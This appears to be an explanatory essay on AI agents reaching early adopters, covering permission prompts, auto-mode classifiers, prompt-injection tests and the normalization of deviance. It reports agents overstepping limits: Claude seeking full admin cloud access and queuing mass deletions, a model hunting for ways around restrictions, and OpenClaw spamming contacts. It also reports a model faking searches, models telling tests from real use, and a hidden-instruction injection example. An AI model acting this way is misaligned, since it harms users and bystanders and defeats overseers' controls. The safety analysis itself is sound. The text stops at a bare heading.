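# Early adopters as unwitting testers of risky AI agents

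## What AI agents do and who uses them first

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Agents became a normal part of programming work during 2025 and 2026, and versions for ordinary consumers have followed. They reach the public before all their failures are known and their safeguards are settled, so early adopters do much of the testing. This may be a good way to find failures while there is still time to fix them, but it may also get many people used to dangerous practices. The outcome depends partly on what an agent does with an instruction and where a person can step in.

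### From instruction to result

When a programmer asks for help with a bug, a chatbot suggests a fix as text, which the programmer reads, pastes in and runs. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an agent, which reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and commits the result to the project's history under the user's own credentials, with few checkpoints. If the agent misreads the request, the programmer can permanently lose work rather than just get a poor answer.

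*How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again to check the fix. A language model chooses each step, rather than the user. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the step and returns the output to the model as text. This loop repeats until the task is complete, which can take dozens of actions.

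A person has to carry out anything a chatbot suggests, so every action passes a human check even if no one planned one. An agent carries out actions itself, so its designers have to replace that check. In Claude Code, the user can follow the work as it happens, and the program logs every message, tool use and result on the user's computer. Pressing Esc stops the agent and cancels the command it is running, though this only helps a user who is watching. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and pressing Esc twice opens a menu for going back to an earlier state.

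The undo function reverses only the edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding will not restore a file that the agent changed by running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The function also cannot reverse what the agent does on other computers, such as changing customer records in a database, updating a live website, or sending a request to an outside service.

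### Permissions, credentials and hidden instructions

The main preventive safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the agent acts. For example, the agent might ask whether it may delete an old folder of test data, then wait for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

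Approving an agent's actions is a different job from checking its finished code, because even a line-by-line check can miss damage the actions caused. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

Users can also switch the prompts off. In auto-approve mode, also called bypass or "YOLO" mode, the agent acts without asking, so it can delete the folder of test data and the user finds out afterwards or never. One of the Claude Code options that turn this mode on is called "dangerously skip permissions". With milder settings, a user can let the agent edit files within one folder without asking, or permanently approve a particular command, such as the one that runs the tests.

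Since August 2026, Anthropic has been moving its users to auto mode, in which a second AI system (a classifier) rather than the user checks actions before they run. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by noting that users were approving nearly every prompt, many of them probably by reflex. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks designed to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after a round of improvements. Those attacks were far more malicious than ordinary use, so the everyday miss rate may be quite different. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

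The damage a wrong action can do depends on what the agent can access. Agents usually work with their user's credentials (the passwords, keys and logged-in accounts that prove who someone is), and Claude Code can run any command its user can. In an example from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an agent with access to an email account can check the inbox at six in the morning, draft a reply and send it before the owner wakes. An agent can also seek more access than its task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and auto mode stopped it.

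An agent's access is even more dangerous when outsiders can steer the agent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, which can make it act against its user. For example, a restaurant's web page might contain invisible text telling any visiting agent to email its user's calendar to a stranger. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of files and web pages as one body of text, and has to work out which instructions to follow.

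Anthropic commissioned a test of this from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its Codex agent. The result is encouraging, but 72 scenarios is a small sample. Even if they fairly represented the attacks in circulation, a model that resisted all of them could still be vulnerable to as many as 4% of such scenarios, and attackers also write new ones.

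### Who the early adopters are

Programmers are the largest group for which figures exist. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers and reported the results in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Of those who answered the question about agents, 31% used them at work. By April 2026 the share was 59% in the company's survey of 1,100 people, reported in *Agents on a leash* (2026), and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. The rise in use is surely real, but its size is uncertain. The share who used no AI tools at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the two surveys reached somewhat different people.

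Later figures are higher still. JetBrains, which sells programming tools and has its own agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work weekly and 68% used them daily. The share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18% in January to 39%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), an October summary of its next annual survey, gives a lower figure, with 66% of AI users working with coding agents.

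These two results need not conflict. JetBrains counted only professional developers and weighted its sample to resemble the world's developers, while Stack Overflow's survey was also open to others. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, and that the survey's general question about AI use changed in 2026. "Well over half" is probably the most precise estimate these surveys can support.

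So many programmers now use agents that those who do are no longer pioneers. They can still be called early adopters, because the safeguards keep changing. Nine in ten professional developers were already using agents every week, by JetBrains' count, when Anthropic replaced the default way of approving actions in August 2026.

Most of these users describe themselves as careful. In the April survey, 63% said that they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. In October, only 20% of those developing with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer about trust, given by 48% of respondents, was that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. These are self-reports, and people may behave less cautiously than they say.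 Use is also heavy in some sensitive fields. In April, daily use was highest in financial technology, at 55%, although the number of respondents from any one industry must have been small.

Hobbyists took up AI agents with OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*, it stays on in the background, activates at intervals, and reads files, sends emails and runs commands while its owner sleeps. A post on the technology forum Hacker News made it famous in late January 2026. *Agents Unleashed* reports that within days users had installed it millions of times, and Apple's Mac Mini computers had sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run it around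 the clock. A separate machine also keeps the agent away from the owner's main files.

It is harder to tell how many people still use OpenClaw. More than 370,000 GitHub accounts had starred the project by August 2026, but starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it. Steinberger, quoted in the newsletter The AI Corner, counted more than 18,000 people who had filed an issue or proposed a code change in eight months, so a fair number of users report back.

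Ma and colleagues collected 73,093 first-person Reddit posts by ordinary users about OpenClaw. They had a language model sort each post by the value at stake, such as autonomy or affordability, and by whether the agent's use had met it. The value was met in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People seldom write about risk when nothing has worried them, so the second figure is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. It does show that these users notice the dangers and talk about them in public.

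Consumers with no technical background are now starting to use agents too. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for trip planning, expenses and scheduling, on September 8, 2026. It drew more than 500,000 users in its first week, according to *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (ClawBeat, 2026), an automated summary of a report by the news site The Decoder.

### What users know when they start

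Companies release unfinished agents on different terms, and sometimes they announce that the release is a test. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a "research preview", available at first to customers on one plan, who had to switch it on themselves. Those users knew that the feature was provisional and knew who was collecting the results.

Other sellers present an immature product as finished. In February 2026 the founder of ai.com advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" that required no technical skills. The programmer Willison (2026) found that visitors to the site could only reserve a user name. No agent was available to harm anyone, but the founder had already promised security. Customers who believe such a promise have no reason to monitor the agent or report odd behavior.

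Open-source software that comes with warnings lies somewhere in between. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) reports that volunteers still manage OpenClaw and have yet to settle whether it should remain an experimental project or become reliable enough for companies to use. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University security researcher interviewed in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), credits the project with including security pages in its documentation but doubts that most average users would fully understand the problems. Such warnings inform experts, but they mainly shift responsibility onto everyone else. Shea-Blymyer was glad that hobbyists were trying the software before large companies did, because much could be learned from them, but he thought the average user might want to stay away.

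### Putting the question in a form that evidence can answer

Shea-Blymyer's two opinions are compatible, and weighing them requires some terms from safety work. An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a late catch. Anthropic describes a near miss from its own offices. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Any colleagues with jobs running there would have been bystanders, meaning people harmed or put at risk by a tool that someone else chose to use.

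Exposure is the amount of use, measured in sessions, miles or accounts. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate, which helps show whether a tool has many incidents because it is dangerous or because it is widely used. Muse reportedly handled two million prompts in its first week. If one prompt in 100,000 had led to harm, there would have been twenty incidents, enough to produce a run of alarming headlines despite the low rate.

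In a simple model, the number of incidents is about $N \times d \times u$, where $N$ is the number of sessions, $d$ is the average number of dangerous actions an agent attempts per session, and $u$ is the share of those actions that neither the user nor an automatic check stops. Early use helps if users notice and report failures, developers fix them, and other people learn from them, so that $d$ falls or better checks lower $u$. It does harm if users become less watchful, which raises $u$, faster than the tools improve.

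An agent can become safer while using it becomes more dangerous. Suppose fixes cut dangerous attempts from ten per 10,000 sessions to five, but the share that users fail to catch rises from 20% to 60% because they have stopped checking. Incidents then rise from two per 10,000 sessions to three. This model leaves out severity, and one lost database can matter more than a hundred lost scratch files. It is still useful for deciding what to measure: incidents per unit of exposure over time, the delay between a first report and a fix, whether new users run into failures that earlier users already had, and how closely people supervise their agents as they gain experience.

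## The case that early users find failures while they are small

Supporters of early release expect dangerous actions per session to fall quickly, because ordinary use turns up failures that developers would miss on their own. They would rather find those failures now, while the damage is mostly to files and inboxes, than later, when agents run more important things. Versions of this view come from AI companies, research on how factories improve with experience, and open-source programming.

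### Iterative deployment

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger systems and uses what happens with each one to make the next one safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of the policy, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to minimize situations with only "one shot to get it right" by releasing weaker systems first, so that developers and the public could learn while the stakes were fairly low. It added that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits.

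OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest argument, which depends on whether AI progress is continuous. If very powerful AI arrived in one jump, developers could learn little about it from today's systems. They could only practice for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back its early language model GPT-2. If AI instead improves step by step, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it. In that case, OpenAI concludes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and a developer who holds a system back also gives up information.

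OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied this reasoning to agents when the company launched ChatGPT agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he warned that attackers might trick the agent in ways the company could not predict, and advised users to give it as little access as possible. He still thought it important to "begin learning from contact with reality". In his view, OpenAI could not learn all of the agent's dangers in advance, but people could discover the rest without too much harm if they adopted it slowly and carefully.

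OpenAI's best example so far of early use exposing failures while they are small is in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave its own staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Existing tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

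This is good evidence that using agents can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence for releasing agents to the public, because these early users were employees whose sessions OpenAI could watch and whose access it could withdraw.

### Why laboratory tests miss failures

The same thing happens with much simpler machines. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) traced 27 problems that appeared after a computer maker installed two new kinds of machine in its own factories. Both the developers and the users were surprised by 22 of them.

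One machine, which used a camera to find metal patterns on circuit boards, sometimes failed on light yellow boards. The factory's workers knew that board colors varied, but they had happened to send the designers green samples, and nobody had thought to ask about other colors. In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed in the factory. In ten of those 15, the designers had the information but did not see that it mattered. The other seven problems arose from later changes, such as engineers thinning a coating on the boards for an unrelated reason.

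More diligence would have caught some of these problems, but the designers would have had to check every property of a board against every design choice. Running the machine in the factory brought all those details together, and the breakdown showed which one mattered. The study covers only two machines at one company, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the mechanism is general enough to apply to agents.

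Agents run in far more varied surroundings than factory machines do. One person may run an agent on an old laptop with a folder that synchronizes to a partner's computer, a combination that few testers would think to try. If 1% of users have some troublesome setup, a laboratory that tries 20 setups at random has an 82% chance of missing it. A twenty-minute test also cannot reveal a failure that begins in the fifth hour, and OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on.

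*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a dilemma in testing agents before release. Testers often cannot recreate the exact state of the outside systems an agent would use, but letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. So they use substitutes, which can hide problems. One of the design teams von Hippel and Tyre studied used adhesive tape instead of solder paste to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials, and so never saw that parts slid sideways on the paste. A mock inbox may hide an agent's failures in the same way.

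Models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently if they do. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests, and mislabeled only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

Their own method narrows the gap. They take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next response, and count the misbehavior. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences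 between the simulation and the real product. The method also needs records of earlier real use, so it reduces the need for early users but doesn't remove it.

### Lead users and many eyes

Von Hippel's theory of lead users treats the difference between early adopters and later customers as an advantage. Lead users have a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from meeting it. Von Hippel (1986) points out in *Lead Users* that most people cannot judge a very novel product because they have no relevant real-world experience. Lead users have that experience and often act on it. Von Hippel (2005) finds strong evidence in *Democratizing Innovation* that users frequently develop and modify products themselves.

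Lead user theory is about needs and inventions, so applying it to dangers is a stretch. A skilled programmer who keeps backups may recover in minutes from a failure that would disrupt a beginner's work for a week. So lead users may be good at finding failures but give a misleading idea of how much those failures will hurt everyone else.

Open-source programmers make a bolder claim, that with enough users, somebody will find almost any problem and somebody else will see how to fix it. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built in public, worked so well. Linus Torvalds, who founded the project, sometimes released more than one new version a day. Raymond argued in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," because each new user stresses the program in a different way.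 Linux versions also carried labels, so cautious people could stay with a stable one while others tried the newest.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his text messages, and the agent sent more than 500 to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, Boyd complains that the software came out far too early. "There's no 'release too early', since it's open source from the start," replied Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, adding that anyone could take part. He said the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), which shares much of his outlook.

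Steinberger has a point, since an open project needs outsiders to develop, and a private testing period would shut them out. Boyd rewrote parts of the code to make his own copy safer, much as von Hippel would predict. But a project can publish unfinished code on the first day and still discourage people from connecting it to their messages and other real accounts until later.

### The arithmetic of pooled experience

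A simple calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose that an agent causes a disaster, such as deleting a customer database, in 1 session in 10,000. A person who uses it three times each working day has about 750 sessions in a year. The chance that this person never sees a disaster is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{750} \approx 0.93.$$

So about 93% of these users would go a year without the agent doing them serious harm. But 100,000 such users would run 75 million sessions in that year and have about 7,500 disasters. If they reported only 1% of those, the developer would still get 75 reports, which is probably enough to see a pattern.

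Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much a clean record proves. After $n$ trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. This bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. That chance is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which equals 5% when $pn$ is about 3. Medical researchers use the rule when a clinical trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

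For 750 clean sessions the bound is 0.4%, or 1 in 250, so a user whose year was free of failures still cannot rule out a disaster rate forty times the true one. Pooling sessions from many users can lower the bound much further. With about 700,000 sampled items from real ChatGPT use, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could rule out new kinds of misbehavior more common than about 0.003%. Their figure is higher than the rule of three would give because they assumed their audit might miss any kind with fewer than ten examples, and because they allowed for several unknown kinds at once.

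Most of the knowledge about an agent's failures is spread across its users, so the case for early release depends on someone combining what they know. If 100,000 users never compare notes, each has only weak evidence about whether the agent is safe, and nearly all of that evidence is reassuring.

Pooling also has a downside, since many disasters can happen before anyone reports one. At a 1% reporting rate, about 100 happen for every report. If they are spread evenly over the year, there are around 20 a day, and the first report arrives after about five days on average. That much harm may be acceptable if each disaster is a lost scratch folder, but hardly if it is a lost customer database.

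The developer also can't work out the true rate from the 75 reports without knowing what share of cases they represent. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to say how common a side effect is. Analysts sometimes multiply the known cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, but the right multiplier in this example would be 100.

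### Five steps from failure to lesson

A failure protects other people only if people notice it, attribute it to the right cause, report it, fix it, and spread the fix or a warning to everyone still at risk. If each step succeeded half the time, only about 3% of failures would make it through all five. That could be enough for a failure that happens often, but probably not for a rare one.

Supporters mostly assume that users will notice failures. The factory workers von Hippel and Tyre studied could hardly miss a machine that had stopped, and the researchers see such obvious symptoms as the main contribution of field use. An agent, by contrast, may expose a password and still finish its task normally. Near misses are even easier to overlook, since a user may take the good outcome as a sign of safety. OpenAI relies less on users to notice failures because it can search conversations for misbehavior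 with automated audits.

In a section from 2000, Raymond explains that users who do not know the source code tend to report only surface symptoms, leave out important background, and seldom say how to reproduce the bug. Open source helps because a tester can point to the faulty line. This works for the program around an agent, but not for a bad decision by the language model inside it. No line of code contains that mistake, so even an expert is in the same position as a user who does not know the source code.

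Comparing reports can make up for some of this. Suppose 1% of users have a setup in which the agent fails in 1 session in 100, and nobody else is at risk. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the affected users each have seven or eight failures a year, and their reports all involve the same setup. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, likewise found that different settings hold different clues to a problem. A developer can use those clues only if the reports describe the setup.

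Perhaps the boldest assumption is that users will report the failures they find. Raymond notes that Linux contributors were self-selected for being interested enough to learn how the software worked and try to repair it. Steinberger can count on some people like that, but a consumer who wants help with expenses has little reason to file a careful report.

Raymond also expected fixes to come quickly, and Torvalds thought that finding a problem was harder than fixing it. At OpenClaw, many eyes have found problems, but faster than the volunteers could deal with them. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a summary of a talk that Steinberger gave when the project was five months old, reports 1,142 security advisories, or nearly 17 a day. He counted 99 as critical and said that about 60% of the total were closed. Many reports seemed to come from AI tools and few included a useful fix, so checking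 them was the bottleneck. Steinberger also argued that severity scores exaggerated some of the dangers, because few people ran the affected setups.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply a lesson most easily, since it can change the model for everyone at once. People who run their own copy of an agent have to install the new version. Users of a rival product learn nothing unless the first company publishes what went wrong, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Supporters tend to assume that lessons reach users of rival products, although competitors have no obvious reason to share them.

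### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Even if all five steps worked, small failures might teach little about large ones. After an agent sends five hundred unwanted messages, its developer may limit how many it can send, but that may not help anyone stop an agent that slowly works its way around a company's security.

Part of the problem is that some failures are very rare. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. In the example above, 75 million sessions would include seven or eight such catastrophes, but at a 1% reporting rate there would be a 93% chance that nobody reported one. The whole pool of users would then be about as unlikely to learn of this failure as a single user was to learn of the more common one.

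New abilities are a deeper problem because they can bring failures that experience with older systems could not have shown. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's 2025 statement because he thought it inclined OpenAI toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, a lack of evidence would favor release even when early use could not have produced the evidence.

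The best reply is that severe failures often give weaker signs first, which developers can measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a dangerous answer to each of many requests, including some it would nearly always refuse. As the number of requests $n$ grows, so does the highest of these probabilities, $p$, with $-\log(-\log p)$ rising roughly linearly with $\log n$. The researchers fitted that line to the ten riskiest requests in a small sample to estimate the risk in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

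This addresses the problem of rarity, because a developer can act on a tiny probability before the disaster happens. It only partly addresses the problem of new abilities, because Jones and colleagues assume that the small sample and the later use contain the same kinds of request, and they have to know which behavior to look for. For new abilities, supporters have to rely on OpenAI's view that progress is continuous, and on releasing each system to a small group first. The long-running model fits that view well, since its new kind of failure appeared while OpenAI could still pause access.

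How far to rely on early users also depends on how much damage a failure would do. Von Hippel and Tyre regard learning through use as the default, but they expect designers to spend more on anticipating failures where those failures would be serious, such as in nuclear power plants. By that logic, early users could reasonably test an agent that sorts holiday photos, but an agent that controls a company's payments would need far more work before anyone relied on it, even if both ran on the same model.

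## The case that early use makes dangerous practice normal

Supporters of early release hope that people will learn from the failures they notice. Critics argue that people also learn from sessions with no noticed failure, which are the majority. After months without harm, a user may stop checking the agent's commands, colleagues may copy the habit, and a practice that once looked reckless may become normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A group comes to accept breaking a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet. She developed the idea in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

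### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. The fault was in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected gas to damage the rings. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

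Vaughan traced how they reached that last stage. When a booster came back with a damaged ring, engineers formally recorded a possible danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next review compared any new damage with what the previous review had accepted, rather than with the original design. The standard could therefore shift a long way in small steps without anyone deciding to abandon it.

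The pattern of damage made this easier. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with little or no damage would follow a bad one, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, one of their fixes, a heat-resistant putty, seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. When damage went beyond the accepted limits, the circumstances looked so unusual that engineers did not expect a repeat. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

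NASA still acknowledged the danger in its own paperwork. From December 1982 it classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. The Presidential Commission reports that NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 after finding erosion on a backup ring, a sign that the first ring had failed. But NASA waived its O-ring requirements rather than halt flights to redesign the joint, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts.

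A formal review before each launch should have caught this. It had four levels, anyone could attend, and participants were expected to challenge one another. But the senior reviewers depended on analysis from the project groups that had already judged the damage acceptable, so each review gave the earlier judgment more authority. The launch schedule also mattered. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not give engineers the time and money to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

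The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reliance on past flights to Russian roulette in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes a passage in which Vaughan rejects that comparison. In her view, nobody was knowingly gambling, because the engineers' analysis of the damage and the safe flights that followed had convinced them that the shuttle was safe. She also found that they had followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers, and only outsiders looking back could see the practice as deviant.

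Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The 24 safe launches before the Challenger accident did little to settle the disagreement. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those launches.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a similar piece and discounted foam as the probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had made changes after Challenger, such as tracking anomalies over time and including engineers at every level of review. But its safety offices were still funded by the programs they oversaw, and later budget decisions undid some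 of the improvements.

Two disasters at one agency cannot show how often this process ends badly. Every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, and most of those that NASA accepted never destroyed a shuttle. Investigators study the part that failed, which makes the warnings about it look clearer than they did at the time.

### The same argument about AI agents

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Rehberger argues that companies let these models take consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions consistently, particularly when an attacker has planted some of the text they read. This usually goes well, and the companies then lower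 their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". The Presidential Commission, which Vaughan quotes, explained NASA's growing risks in almost the same way: "because they got away with it the last time".

Competition has a similar effect here to NASA's launch schedule. The essay on Embrace The Red points out that large AI companies acknowledge prompt injection and other weaknesses but release their agents anyway, and that, to go faster, people skip precautions such as limiting an agent's access.

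For prompt injection, a clean record may be even weaker evidence of safety than a run of safe flights. Every launch put hot gas against the joints, so a safe return at least showed that the seals had survived it. An agent that has read ten thousand web pages that contained no hidden instructions has never been exposed to the danger. Attackers also choose when to act, and they have more reason to write such instructions once many people have connected agents to their bank accounts.

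The comparison with NASA works less well for ordinary mistakes. NASA had only 24 shuttle launches to learn from before the Challenger disaster. An agent can take dozens of actions in a single session, so its user soon finds out whether it tends to edit the wrong file.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post recommending Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm. If his worry is justified, researchers can demonstrate a weakness repeatedly and see little change, because companies respond to losses but hardly at all to warnings.

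Amazon's experience gives the worry some support. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after failures had cost it orders and revenue. These seem to have been operational failures rather than attacks, but Amazon strengthened human review only after a loss. The case also shows that an organization can correct a risky practice. The Columbia disaster is a reason to doubt that such corrections always last, since NASA had already lost Challenger and its crew.

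### Why uneventful experience breeds confidence

Researchers have tested whether people take comfort from lucky escapes. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower only after a failure.

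In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. A lower estimate could have justified the riskier choice, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small.

Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which near misses influenced risk experts as well as members of the public. Both groups chose less flood insurance if they had experienced a near miss, and some people chose none. Both were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance.

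People can draw opposite lessons from the same event. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the abstract of a later study by the same three researchers on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Participants took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses.

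After Anthropic's near miss, in which auto mode caught Claude's queued deletions, a colleague might conclude either that the safeguard works or that one missed warning would have ended other people's training jobs. Both are true, but the second is more likely to make people check what else the agent can delete.

It is less certain how strongly near misses affect real decisions. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that looked for a "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, prompted evacuations there but struck North Carolina. Those unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in what residents did when the second, Fran, approached.

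Luck can also raise people's confidence even when the outcome is plainly random. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take a guaranteed 25 cents or choose harder targets that paid up to $8 for five correct guesses. In three experiments, people who had guessed well at first chose riskier bets. An earlier experiment with a cruder measure of risk-taking found no effect.

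Many agent users have not had even a near miss, so the more relevant question is how people judge a danger they have rarely or never seen. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The others saw two unlabeled buttons. Each press showed a sample outcome, and they could press each button as often as they liked before making a choice that counted for money.

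In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble had a slightly larger expected loss, at 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Much of this gap came from what the students happened to see. Their samples were small, with a median of 15 presses per problem across both buttons, and a small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Twelve of the 25 students who sampled this problem saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Six of the other thirteen (46%) took it, not far from the figure for students who had read the odds.

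Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than early ones did. Across the six problems, the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. This too makes people discount rare events, since a rare event has seldom happened recently.

The students were playing for two cents a point, and their 10% chance of a loss was high compared with the chance of the worst agent failures. But the sampling problem gets worse as events become rarer, and most users of an agent that seldom causes a disaster would go a year without seeing one. Publishing the failure rate would help, because users could then decide from stated odds, as some of the students did. But it might not be enough. In the flood and hurricane experiments, people who had information pointing to a high risk still felt safer because they had escaped harm before.

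### How one person's habit becomes a group's norm

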